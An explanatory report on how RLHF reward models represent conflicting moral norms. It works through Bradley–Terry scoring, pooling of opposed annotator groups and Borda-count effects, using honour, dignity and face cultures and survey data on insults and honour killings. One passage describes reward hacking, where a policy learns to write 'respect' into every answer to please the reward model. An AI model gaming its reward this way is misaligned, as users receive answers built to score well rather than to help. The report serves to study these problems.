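# Representing culturally diverse moral norms in a learned reward model

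## What a reward model is and what it is asked to represent

A reward model is a learned function that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an open question. They collect judgments about answers, fit a function to those judgments, and train the assistant to give answers that the function scores highly. When the judgments come from people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

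Fitting a reward model is harder for moral questions because societies differ in their moral norms, which are shared expectations about what people in a given role and situation should or should not do. Members of two societies may therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders, each with good reasons by their own standards. Whether one learned function can represent both groups is only partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "represent" and "one function" mean.

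This report uses one example throughout. A user writes that another man insulted the user's mother in front of the neighbours, and asks what he should do. The assistant has three candidate replies: ignore the insult, seek an apology through a respected elder, or answer the man publicly. Some readers see ignoring it as clearly the mature choice. Under an honour logic, where a person's worth rests on a reputation he has to defend, ignoring it may look like abandoning his mother. The user has not said which norms he or his neighbours live by.

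### From a preference pair to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's standard recipe to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it replies to the user instead of merely continuing the user's text. The resulting model is called the policy, and the later steps are meant to improve its answers.

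The policy then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the annotator, marks the better one. The prompt, answers and label make up a preference pair. In the running case, one pair might set "ignore it" against "go through the elder". Annotators often mark their choice on a scale (for example, five points, or eight if the designers want to rule out ties), but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. Developers like comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But the label is relative, so both answers may be bad. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense.

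The rejected answer in a pair may come from the current policy, an earlier version, a generator built to produce bad answers, or a human writer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If no pair in the data includes a mediated apology, the score for the elder reply is an extrapolation from other texts.

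A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, starts with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, adds a layer that outputs the number, and trains the model on pairwise human preferences. The paper treats the number as a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) writes the reward model as a function *r* from prompt–answer pairs to real numbers. The function has to score every possible pair, including the vast majority that no annotator has read.

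What connects the scores to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in scores. For a prompt *x* and answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the function to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

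The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73 per cent. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. If two answers both recommend something cruel, one will still score higher than the other. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt and the constant cancels each time. A score of 2 on one question and 1 on another therefore does not, by itself, show that the first answer is better.

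Scores also put the answers in a single order. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match those preferences, which is why *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes standard RLHF as restricted to transitive preferences.

The formula also has no term for the person judging. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out the implicit assumption that all annotators share the same underlying preference mechanism. A prediction of 73 per cent could describe people who all waver in the same way, or a population in which roughly three quarters firmly disagree with the rest. Once the labels are pooled, the formula treats these two cases alike.

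The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N, in which the policy draws N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour, on 222 test items in which a character has to decide how to act. A separate language model rated the selected answers from 1 to 5. Answers picked at random averaged 3.60, the best of eight averaged 3.89, and the best of sixteen averaged 3.92. The gain is modest, and part of it may reflect agreement with the judge, because the same language model also produced the reward model's training labels.

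Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *y* is an answer that the policy π produces, π_ref is the model from which training started, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. The number τ sets the strength of the brake.

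The brake is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Suppose annotators liked answers that mention respect. A policy optimised strongly against the resulting reward model will learn to write "respect" into everything, whether or not the advice is good. Researchers call this reward hacking. Liu and colleagues point out that a large N in best-of-N carries the same risk, since drawing more answers raises the chance of including one that the reward model overrates. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs (direct preference optimisation), but this method still assumes one hidden score per answer.

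### Describing a norm, predicting a preference, acting on either

Someone who asks whether a reward model can represent honour norms may be asking whether a function can describe what each culture judges right, whether it can predict which answer a given person will prefer, or whether an assistant should act on such a description or prediction. People often treat these as one question, but answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

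A descriptive claim about a norm states a fact about a community. "Most people in this town would think less of a man who let the insult pass" is true or false, and an observer who disapproves of the norm can state it as accurately as one who shares it. Bradley–Terry training instead fits a reward model to choices between answers. An annotator from the town might say that his neighbours expect a public reply to the insult, which is a perceived norm, and that going to the elder would be wiser, which is a personal endorsement. Shown two answers from an assistant, he might then pick the one that recommends ignoring the insult, because its tone is kinder and the other lectures him. These three judgments are consistent, but only the last enters the training data.

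Lambert reports that some behavioural economists doubt whether people actually have preferences. They treat the term as a methodological tool that indirectly captures psychological dispositions, perceived norms, ethical duties and legal constraints. If they are even partly right, a preference label on a moral question reflects a mixture of these, which the reward model then learns.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers some evidence that the same language model can weigh loyalty differently depending on the question it is asked. The researchers gave commercial language models dilemmas and asked separately what is morally right, what a person would actually do, and what the model itself would decide. The models gave loyalty more weight when predicting human behaviour than when answering the other two questions. Because the respondents were language models, the result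 reveals little about people. The researchers note that a decision policy that systematically plays down loyalty may be coherent but still culturally selective. Such a policy would play down part of what a man is asking about when his mother has been insulted.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests moral scoring directly with Moral Stories, a dataset in which each item pairs an action that follows a social norm with one that violates it. It leaves the norm out of the prompt and checks whether the reward model still scores the norm-following action higher. This is a sensible test, since real users seldom state the norm either. But every item has one norm and one right answer, so a reward model could pass perfectly and still be of no use where two communities hold different norms about the same situation.

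What to do is a different kind of question, and more labels will not answer it. Even if a perfect survey found that four in five people in the user's town expect a public reply, it would not follow that the assistant should recommend one. The user may be among the fifth who don't expect it, a reply may lead to harm to the other man or the user's own family, or the assistant may do better to lay out the options and their likely consequences for the user. Lambert connects theories that infer preferences from people's choices with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". An assistant that always recommends ignoring insults is not neutral either, because it applies somebody's norm to a user who may not share it.

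No step in the ordinary RLHF pipeline requires anyone to notice this gap. The reward model begins as a summary of what annotators chose, then becomes a rule for what to tell the user as soon as best-of-N or reinforcement learning uses it. Dai and Fleisig make a related complaint. They divide preference modelling into two problems, extending known preferences to new answers and deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and they find that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on the first. Researchers cannot combine preferences well or badly until someone has said what the combination is for.

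### What "a single learned objective" can mean

On the most literal reading, a single objective is a function r(x, y) that gives answer y to prompt x the same score, whoever is asking. This is the pooled reward model, which developers train on everyone's labels with no information about who gave them. Most of the standard theory describes this case. If two communities rank the public reply and the elder reply in opposite orders for the same prompt, a pooled function can match at most one of the rankings.

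A single objective can also be a function that takes the culture as an additional input, r(x, y, *c*). The network and its parameters are the same for every culture, but the same reply may score high for one value of *c* and low for another. The reward model of Yuan and colleagues takes this form, scoring an answer given a culture, a scenario and a question. Their scenarios cover 19 cultures, and they used the model first for best-of-N selection and then to train policies.

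Its labels, though, come from a language model rather than from people in those cultures stating what they prefer. Yuan and colleagues had the language model rate candidate answers against a written norm, then turned the ratings into preference pairs. The reward function therefore learned how well an answer fits a norm as written. This is closer to describing a norm than to predicting a preference, and it misses whatever the written norm leaves out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn of this risk in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*: a system may reproduce what passes for a country's dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement within the country.

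The difference between these two readings is smaller than it seems. A prompt is text, so if the user's message mentions where he lives, r(x, y) already has the culture as part of *x*. A reward model is culture-conditioned rather than pooled if it receives this information and its training pairs made it useful for predicting preferences. Because reward scores have no fixed zero, comparisons that each hold the culture fixed don't determine how scores for different cultures relate. A higher score for the public reply under one culture than under another therefore does not show that the first culture approves of it more.

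On the remaining reading, one model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. For the public reply, the distribution might have two peaks, one high and one low, where a pooled model would give a score in between. Wu and Bodhwani mention a method of this general type, distributional preference learning, among several meant to keep disagreement visible inside a reward or preference model. They caution that none of these methods can recover options that annotators were never shown.

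A range is appealing when the developers do not know who belongs to which culture, but it shows only that people disagree about an answer, not who holds which view. Best-of-N also cannot pick the highest of three ranges without a rule for ranking them. Ranking by the average gives the larger group more weight. Ranking by the low end favours the reply that its harshest critics object to least, which may be a reply nobody would have chosen. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty. Before fitting a richer model, the developer has to decide whether it should represent average utility, a subgroup's utility, one person's utility, or some robust aggregate of them all.

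## How honour, dignity and face norms treat harm

A reward model trained on written norms, like that of Yuan and colleagues, depends on how fully those norms are written down. "In an honour culture a man defends his family's name" leaves out whether a muttered remark calls for a defence or only a public one does, whether he must act or merely may, and who holds this belief. Before anyone collects labels, the norm needs enough detail that two people could check an answer against it and mostly agree.

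### Writing a norm down

A usable record of a norm includes who acts, toward whom and in front of which audience. It also includes what counts as the injury, which responses the norm forbids, permits or requires, who holds the norm, and the evidence that they hold it.

Small changes in these entries change the advice. If the other man had insulted the user's mother in private, an honour norm might require much less of the user. He can go to the elder without losing standing if the norm merely permits a public reply, but not if it requires one. The entries on holder and evidence distinguish the norms people perceive from the norms they personally endorse.

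Psychologists who compare cultures often sort norms into three "cultural logics" (dignity, face and honour), each a set of shared beliefs, values and practices organised around one theme. *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. In a dignity logic, every person has an equal and inalienable worth that other people's actions can't easily reduce, and people look to their own standards and to the law. In a face logic, a person's worth comes largely from others, who grant it when the person meets the obligations of their role, and people protect it by restraint and humility. In an honour logic, people's worth depends both on how they see themselves and on their reputation, which they have to claim and defend and which they share with their family.

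Here is the record for the running case under each of them.

| Entry | Honour logic | Dignity logic | Face logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The son, as a man who answers for the family's name | The mother or the son, each as an individual | The son, as someone with a role in a family and a neighbourhood |
| Toward whom | The man who gave the insult | The same man, or nobody | The same man, and everyone who has to go on living beside both families |
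| Audience | The neighbours, whose opinion decides whether the family keeps its standing | Of little importance | The neighbours, who are also watching how the son behaves |
| Injury | A loss of reputation for mother, son and family, which lasts until someone answers it | Hurt feelings; the mother's worth stays the same | A loss of face for the family, and a breach of harmony |
| Response | Requires a visible answer; permits a public reply or an apology through the elder; forbids letting it pass | Permits ignoring it or objecting calmly; forbids threats and violence | Expects restraint and favours the elder; discourages a public quarrel |
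| Holder and evidence | Middle Eastern and North African survey samples, as a perceived norm and a personal value | British and American samples, as a perceived norm and a personal value | Japanese and Korean samples, as a perceived norm only |

The last row rests on survey data. The other rows apply general descriptions to one particular quarrel and could be wrong. Vignoles and colleagues did not ask about a mother insulted in front of the neighbours. Their closest statement was "People should not allow others to insult their family", and a man can agree with that and still think he should go to the elder. The response entry therefore needs separate evidence from people who have considered this particular case.

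### Where the three logics disagree about harm

In an honour culture, an insult does damage because it changes what other people think they can do to the person insulted. Readers who hold a dignity logic tend to think an insult is unpleasant but harmless unless the hearer lets it hurt, which is reasonable if the hearer can call the police but may be a mistake otherwise. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) explains why, using the example of herders, whose wealth is easy to steal. Where law enforcement is weak, corrupt or too far away, a herder's protection is his reputation for hitting back, and if he lets a small affront pass, others will see him as an easy target. *Cultures of honor* (Uskul, Cross and colleagues, 2024) traces the norm in the American South to the same condition. Men who suffered affronts, threats or theft often had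 no legal recourse, so others expected them to settle the matter themselves.

The history is open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues accept some evidence for rival explanations of Southern violence, including heat, poverty and the legacy of slavery, and call the culture of honour only the best single explanation. But the argument about reputation applies beyond herding societies, wherever people have to protect themselves and others are watching.

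The three logics also differ on who is harmed. Under a dignity logic, an insult to a man's mother wrongs her but not him, even if he cares about it. Under an honour logic, each relative's standing depends on the others, so one remark can injure a whole household, and so can one relative's conduct. Face works in a similar way, since people try to protect the face of those close to them as well as their own. An annotator rating how much harm an answer does could therefore be considering one person or several.

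Dignity, face and honour norms disagree most sharply about retaliation. Under a dignity logic, hitting back adds a second wrong to the first, and under a face logic it spreads the disturbance. Under an honour logic it can repair the injury, because it restores the reputation that the insult took away and warns others off. But the honour norm does not approve of all violence. Cohen and colleagues cite national surveys in which white Southern men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general. They were more likely to approve of it in defence of a house or in answer to an affront, and to call a man who failed to fight "not much of a man". One observer wrote in 1934 that courts in much of the South could not convict a killer whose victim had insulted him, provided the killer had first given warning and a chance to retract or make amends. An apology could therefore satisfy the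 norm, and the elder reply may suit an honour logic better than outsiders suppose.

Vignoles and colleagues describe a standard account of honour in which duties also differ by gender, with men expected to be strong and women to be sexually pure. Their own data show little of this difference. Women and men in the same society gave very similar answers, and the only significant difference was that women were more likely to think that people around them worry about losing sexual propriety. This does not refute the standard account, because many of the statements were about what "people" should do. A brother and sister may both strongly agree that people should defend their family, while both assuming that he will do the defending and that her behaviour is what he will have to defend. A record that omits the actor's gender would miss this difference in their duties.

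### Whether every moral wrong is a harm

So far, "harm" has covered hurt feelings, lost reputation and broken harmony. Moral psychologists disagree about whether the term should be that broad.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder thinks harm covers only part of morality. In a 1997 chapter, he and his colleagues sorted the reasons people give for moral judgments into three ethics. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and the main concerns are harm, rights and fairness. In the ethics of community, a person is a member of a family or group with a particular place in it, and the concerns are duty, hierarchy and loyalty. In the ethics of divinity, a person has something sacred within them, and the concerns are purity, sin and pollution. Shweder expects to find all three in most societies, in different proportions. Dignity norms draw mostly on autonomy. Honour and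 face norms draw on community, and honour rules about women's chastity often draw on divinity as well.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue instead that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the worse the act seems. On this view, cultures disagree because they see different victims. A devout person who condemns a private blasphemy sincerely believes that it harms someone, perhaps the blasphemer's soul or the community. In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported experiments in which participants saw victims in offences designed to be victimless, and saw them more readily when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the idea that people invent a victim afterwards to justify their verdict.

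A critic can fairly object that a theory which counts damage to a soul or a family name as harm is very hard to refute. Researchers can test it only by measuring perceived harm separately from the moral verdict and checking whether one tracks the other, and even a strong correlation would not show which came first. Shweder's scheme has a different weakness, because it classifies the reasons people give for a judgment, and those reasons may have had little to do with how they reached it.

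Suppose a neighbour condemns the son for doing nothing. On Shweder's account, the neighbour may be holding him to a duty without thinking that his silence harmed anybody. On Gray and Schein's account, the neighbour sees the mother as harmed because her son left her exposed. Asking the neighbour whether the son did wrong and, separately, whether anyone was harmed could show which account fits.

Two annotators can follow the instruction "prefer the less harmful answer" in good faith and choose opposite replies, because one sees harm in quarrelling and the other in staying silent. The injury entry should therefore use the words of the people who hold the norm, such as "the family loses standing with its neighbours", because a label of "harm: yes" or "harm: no" doesn't record what the injury is.

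### The insult experiments

Cohen and colleagues tried to show in the laboratory that an insult harms some men more than others. They ran three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South of the United States. The first had 42 northern and 41 southern participants. On average, the southerners had spent 87 per cent of their lives in the South and the northerners 4 per cent.

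Each student had to carry a form down a narrow hallway, where a man working for the researchers was standing at a filing cabinet. On the student's way back, the man slammed the drawer, bumped him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole". Two observers who were pretending to do homework rated how angry and how amused the student looked. A control group walked the same hallway without the bump. Afterwards the students did several tasks, including finishing a story in which a man at a party repeatedly makes advances to another man's fiancée.

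Insulted southerners wrote the most violent story endings, averaging 2.30 on a three-level scale of violence, against 1.40 for southerners who had not been insulted. Northerners averaged 1.73 with the insult and 2.05 without. In the second experiment, testosterone rose by 12 per cent in insulted southerners, 6 per cent in insulted northerners and 4 per cent in both control groups. The third experiment measured how close students came to a large man walking straight at them in a hallway before they gave way. According to a later textbook, northerners stepped aside at about five feet whether or not they had been insulted, while southerners gave way at about nine feet normally and about three feet after an insult. Southerners who had not been insulted thus wrote the mildest stories and made room soonest, as one might expect where rudeness is dangerous.

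Replication Index's blog post *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) compares the textbook's account with the figures in the original paper and finds the paper's results much more mixed. In the textbook's account, insulted southerners flashed with anger. In the paper, observers rated them angrier than insulted northerners, 3.05 against 2.34 on a seven-point scale, but the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the later experiments gave weak and inconsistent results on emotion. The story effect did not reappear in the second experiment, which used different scenarios. Several other measures, including willingness to accept electric shocks, showed no regional difference in the effect of the insult. Cohen and colleagues took these null results to mean that the insult matters only where honour is at stake. Replication Index objects that they never tested whether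 the significant effects differed from the null ones, and adds that it could not find any replication of the experiments.

Another weakness of the hormone result is that the test compared insulted southerners with the average of the other three groups. A significant result therefore doesn't show that they differed from insulted northerners in particular. According to Replication Index, only the hallway confrontation is statistically clear among the results it checked.

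In a later study, *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, Kim and Guerzhoy (2024) used a language model to find personal attacks in a Reddit debating forum and to sort users into Southern and other Americans by the locations on matching profiles elsewhere. Both groups replied to 51.4 per cent of the attacks on them. Among those who replied, the 292 southerners attacked back 25.3 per cent of the time on average, and the 849 others 20.6 per cent. As the theory predicts, the groups differed in how often they retaliated but hardly at all in how often they started fights. However, a profile location is a rough proxy for a norm, and only one of the datasets the researchers examined held enough attacks to analyse. The southerners who replied also did not retaliate in about three quarters of cases, so predictions of an individual southerner's behaviour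 from the regional norm would usually be wrong.

These results are suggestive evidence for the record's injury entry, because an insult seems to bother some groups of men more than others. They are much weaker evidence for the response entry. A rise in testosterone doesn't show that a student thought he ought to do anything, and the Michigan samples included no women.

### What people value and what they think others value

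Vignoles and colleagues asked about these norms directly, first surveying 2,942 students in 11 societies: Spain, Italy, Greece, the Greek Cypriot community, Türkiye, Lebanon, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a seven-point scale, the students rated how far they agreed with 22 statements about honour, face and dignity, and then how far they thought most people in their society would agree. In a second survey, the researchers put the honour questions to 5,471 adults in 14 societies, adding Canada, Tunisia and the Turkish Cypriot community.

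These are the regional scores for honour values:

| Region | Students, perceived norm | Students, own values | Adults, perceived norm | Adults, own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Southeast Europe | 0.06 | −0.27 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Latin Europe | −0.17 | −0.53 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Anglo-Western | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| East Asia | −0.46 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

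A score of zero is the average of the five regions in that column, so a negative score doesn't mean that people reject honour. The two 0.80s are measured from separate averages, so they don't show that students in the Middle East and North Africa value honour exactly as much as they think their neighbours do.

The regions can be compared by rank, and their ranking changes with the question. The Middle Eastern and North African samples come first in every column. East Asian students rank last for perceived norms but second for their own values, while Southeast Europeans rank second for perceived norms and fourth for their own values in both surveys. Several of the lower scores are too close together to rank with confidence. In both surveys, however, Southeast European samples saw honour values as significantly more normative than East Asian samples did, but did not hold those values significantly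 more strongly themselves. Vignoles and colleagues suspect that people in Greece and Cyprus overestimate how much their compatriots care about honour, perhaps because the norm is changing. Answers about defending the family's reputation varied more with age there than in the other regions.

The two questions can lead to different advice for the user whose mother was insulted. If he is Greek and wants to know what the neighbours will think, the perceived norm is the relevant evidence. If he wants a course of action he can live with, his own values matter more, and a regional average is a poor guide to those. The survey also found that honour values form a single dimension when societies are compared, but split into two among individuals within a society, one for defending the family's reputation and one for self-promotion and retaliation. A person can therefore care strongly about his family's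 reputation without wanting to fight anyone over it.

Face and honour values don't fit their expected regions neatly. East Asian students saw face values as the norm in their societies, but Middle Eastern and North African students personally endorsed them most. East Asian students also reported at least as much personal concern about family reputation and sexual propriety, both supposedly marks of honour, as Middle Eastern and North African students did. Spain and Italy, long treated as textbook honour cultures, had results similar to those of Britain and the United States. Only dignity values followed the expected pattern, with Anglo-Western students scoring highest on both personal endorsement and perceived societal norms.

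The researchers also tested whether honour values explain psychological differences between Mediterranean and other students. Perceived norms accounted for two of the four predicted differences, and personal honour values accounted for none. The two were a tendency to feel emotions such as pride and anger more strongly than closeness or shame, and a tendency to remember events as an onlooker would see them. This fits the idea that living among people who seem to value honour shapes people whether or not they value it themselves, but the analysis covered only 22 groups and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

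Vignoles and colleagues conclude that an honour logic plays a role in Mediterranean societies but that calling them "honour cultures" is oversimplistic. Their student survey kept only members of each country's majority ethnic group who were born there and had lived there for at least half their lives, so it doesn't cover British Asians, for example, or what happens to honour norms after migration. An accurate holder entry might read "students at the University of Crete, 2019 to 2021, describing what most Greeks think", which is clumsier than "honour culture" but supported by the evidence.

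### Honour-based violence

Honour-based violence is violence that its perpetrators justify as protecting or restoring honour. It needs its own record because almost every entry differs from the running case. The actor is usually a male relative, and the target is usually a woman in his own family rather than a man outside it. The injury is typically her alleged sexual conduct, which may be only a rumour. Agreeing that people should not let others insult their family does not show whether someone thinks a man may kill his sister.

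Surveys about honour killings find disagreement within each population studied. *Honor Killings in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (AlQahtani, Almutairi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a questionnaire answered by 856 ninth-grade pupils in Amman, Jordan. A sizeable number thought it acceptable to kill a female relative who had dishonoured the family, and about twice as many boys as girls thought so. Support was higher in poorly educated families and in those with five or more children. Among boys, it was also higher where the father disciplined harshly. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, neither religion nor its intensity made a difference. The review gives no percentages, and ninth-graders in one city don't represent Jordan, let alone the region. The review also describes a survey of 695 adults in Pakistan, in which men and women hardly differed, but older, rural and extended-family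 respondents were more approving.

Jabali, Hamamra and Ayyoub (2025), in *Palestinian students' attitudes toward honor killing crimes*, surveyed 178 students at An-Najah National University in the West Bank, 126 of them women. They report in their summary that a significant portion justified killing people who have extramarital sex, and that men endorsed honour-based violence more strongly. Their tables show weaker support for killing than this suggests. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), five of the six statements in which the respondent says he or she would kill a woman averaged between 1.83 and 2.15. In their regressions, they found no effect of gender on acceptance of killing.

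The sixth statement, about killing an unrelated woman merely for being friends with men, averaged 4.37, which means strong agreement on the stated scale. Jabali and colleagues read this score as strong disagreement, which is more plausible but doesn't match the scale. Including the statement raises the average from 1.95 for the other five to 2.35 for all six.

Students also rated a set of statements that men or women who have illicit relationships should "be put to death". These drew more support, and two of the eight averages were just above the midpoint of 3, at 3.17 and 3.16. But the wording doesn't specify who would do the killing, so a student thinking of a court and a student thinking of a brother could give the same answer. If a record omits the actor, later analysis can't recover it. The same students gave their strongest support, 4.54, to repealing laws that are lenient toward honour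 crimes.

The sample is small, mostly female and from one university. Fewer students answered than the 300 selected, and the researchers attribute this partly to fear of condemnation or legal trouble. Those who answered may have hidden views they expected others to condemn.

*Factors associated with 'honour killing' in Afghanistan and the occupied Palestinian Territories* (Gibbs, Said and colleagues, 2019) asked women whether members of their family had ever killed a female relative in the name of honour. In Afghanistan, 33 of 1,461 women (2.3 per cent) said yes, as did 41 of 535 (7.7 per cent) in the Palestinian territories. Within Afghanistan, the share ranged from about 1 in 100 in Kabul province to 1 in 16 in Nangarhar. These figures are not rates of killing, because "family" can include distant kin and several women may have reported the same death. The Afghan women had volunteered for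 an aid trial aimed at the poorest households, whereas the Palestinian sample was nationally representative.

The figures also don't measure approval, since a woman who reports a killing in her family may abhor it. After adjusting for other factors, Gibbs and colleagues found that a woman's own patriarchal attitudes were associated with reporting a killing only among unmarried Afghans. Other violence in the home was more consistently associated with reporting one. Married Afghan women whose husband and mother-in-law had both hit them in the past year had roughly ten times the odds of reporting a killing, though the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few cases. Inferring a community's norm from the number of killings would mistake the conduct of its most violent families for the beliefs of everyone else.

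The perpetrators' justification also includes the factual claim that the killing restores the family's standing. AlQahtani and colleagues describe interviews with 23 Palestinian relatives of murdered women, and by their account the killings did not restore it. Neighbours, friends and employers shunned the families, and the relatives could not mourn openly.

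## Whether one score can represent conflicting norms

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on pooled labels of the insult from two communities whose norms conflict. The model will give each reply a single score, which the developer can work out with simple arithmetic.

### What pooling does to opposed groups

Take two of the replies, ignoring the insult and answering the man publicly. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer ignoring it, and each of them chooses that reply with probability 0.90. The other 40 per cent prefer the public answer just as firmly, so they choose ignoring with probability 0.10. The share of all labels in favour of ignoring is

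0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58

Bradley–Terry training sets the gap between the two scores so that the predicted share matches this one. The gap is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

The model would learn the same gap if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked ignoring 58 times in 100. A model trained only on the majority would instead learn a gap of ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20 in favour of ignoring, and one trained only on the minority would learn an equally large gap against it.

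A small gap in pooled scores can still make an assistant strongly favour one answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised objective. The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / τ) and rescales. If τ is 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds of recommending ignoring over the public answer by about 25. A model that initially wrote the two replies equally often would then recommend ignoring about 96 per cent of the time, even though the gap came from a 58–42 split.

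Now suppose the minority feels more strongly and chooses the public answer with probability 0.99.

| Minority's probability of choosing the public answer | Pooled share for ignoring | Pooled gap | Average of the group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.58 | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.544 | +0.18 | −0.52 |

The last column weights each group's own gap by its size. In the second row that is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60, or −0.52, so the weighted average ranks the public answer higher while the pooled model still ranks ignoring higher. The two disagree because the logistic function flattens near its ends. Raising the minority's probability of choosing the public answer from 0.90 to 0.99 more than doubles its gap but changes only 9% of its choices. Even if the minority always chose the public answer, the pooled share for ignoring would be 0.54, so a stronger minority preference could not reverse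 the pooled ranking.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of conflicting preferences. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer ones lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

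### Whether the groups' scores share a scale

The −0.52 proves that the pooled model picked the wrong reply only if a gap of 4.60 in the minority reflects about twice as much concern as a gap of 2.20 in the majority, and the choices don't establish this.

In the Bradley–Terry model, one person's choice between A and B depends on β × (u(A) − u(B)), where u is how much the person values an answer and β is how reliably their choices follow their values. Only the product can be estimated from choices. The minority may reach 0.99 because its members care more, or because they care exactly as much as the majority but answer more consistently, perhaps because their norm is explicit and everyone learned it as a child. Under the second explanation, both groups have differences of the same size and the average is +0.44, in favour of ignoring, so the same labels can support either verdict.

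Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce identical choice frequencies and still differ in average utility. If each annotator judges only one pair, the labels can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. This would improve moral data, but the developer would still have to decide how to weigh one person's strong preference against another's.

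*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, a well-known argument in economics for adding up individual utilities. The theorem shows that social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank gambles consistently, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. But multiplying one person's utilities by ten gives that person ten times the weight in the sum without changing any of their choices, so treating people symmetrically already requires a common scale. The theorem also concerns gambles, whereas reward scores rank definite answers.

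A developer can put everyone's utilities on the same scale by convention, for instance by having them all run from 0 to 1. The convention assigns the same stakes to a man who thinks an unanswered insult ruins his family and a man who finds it mildly annoying. That may be a defensible way to give people equal standing, but it is a moral decision that the developer can't settle by collecting more comparison data.

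### The voting rule inside the reward model

With three replies, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders options by their average rate of winning against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training produces this ranking, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the observed one. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as the observed averages.

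Suppose three annotators rank "public answer" first, "elder" second and "ignore" third, while two others rank "elder" first, "ignore" second and "public answer" third. Each reply earns two points for every first place and one for every second place.

| Reply | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek an apology through the elder | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.70 |
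| Answer publicly | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Ignore the insult | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

The elder wins, although a majority puts the public answer first. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict that annotators will choose the elder over the public answer about 58 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 40 per cent of the time. The elder's single score must also account for its five wins out of five over ignoring, and it can't fit both results.

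The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a score function that can give each answer any value, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In this example, which answer scores highest depends on how the pairs are drawn. Suppose the answers came from a generator that recommended ignoring the insult less than a fifth of the time and recommended the other two responses equally often. The public answer would then score highest, even though the annotators' preferences had not changed.

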